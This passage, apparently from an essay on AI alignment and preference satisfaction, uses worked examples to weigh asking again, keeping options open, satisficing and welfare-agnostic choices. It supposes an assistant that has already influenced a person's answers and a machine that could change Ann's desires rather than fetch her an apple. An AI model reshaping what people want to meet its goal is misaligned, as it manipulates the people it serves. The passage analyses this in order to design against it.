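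Asking again also works badly if the assistant has already influenced the answer, as in Carroll and colleagues' lock-in cases. Alice could say in advance what would count as a good reason to abandon her diet, and someone other than the assistant could check whether she has such a reason. Asking again will never help Mira, whose younger and older selves each want whatever the other wants. The trustee would do better to ask whether she would enjoy living in the house.

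When the answers stay unclear, the system can try to keep options open. Yudkowsky recommended this wherever predictions about people's wishes diverge. He also thought an AI should need less evidence to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake.

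Mira's trustee could rent the house out for a year in case she forms a view of her own. Suppose the delay lowers the value of the outcome by 1 point, and a wrong final decision would lower it by 10. Waiting is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of the right decision by more than 10 percentage points. But waiting isn't always possible or neutral. Someone who needs a kidney may die while the system waits for more consistent answers, and a philosopher who keeps two careers open for too long may lose both.

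A system could also aim for an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one. Ann's desire for an apple has strength 5, but instead of fetching one, a machine could make her want her banana with strength 9. If the machine needs a score of only 4, fetching the apple is enough, and it has no reason to prefer changing her, though nothing forbids it from doing so. If the shop has run out of apples, leaving her alone scores 0, and changing her is the only way to reach 4. So a lower goal removes the incentive to change her only when ordinary help is enough to meet it. The designer also has to tell the machine to accept falling short when the only way to reach the goal is to change what Ann wants.

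Sometimes a system can make an acceptable choice without knowing how well off someone is. Suppose Sam's other desires contribute −6 to his welfare and he also wants, with strength 10, to be *well* off. His welfare could consistently be 4 or −16. If some peanuts would raise the contribution of his other desires by 3, his welfare would become 7 or −13, a gain of 3 either way. If the same peanuts would benefit his neighbour by only 2, the system can give them to Sam without deciding which level is right.

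This doesn't work if the help removes one of the two answers. Suppose that finding Sam a job would raise the contribution of his other desires from −6 to 11. He would then be well off even if his desire to be well off were frustrated, so the only consistent answer is that the desire is satisfied and his welfare is 21. That is a gain of 17 if he started at 4, and of 37 if he started at −16. If the job would benefit his neighbour by 25, who should get the job depends on whether Sam started at 4 or −16, and his preferences don't determine which.
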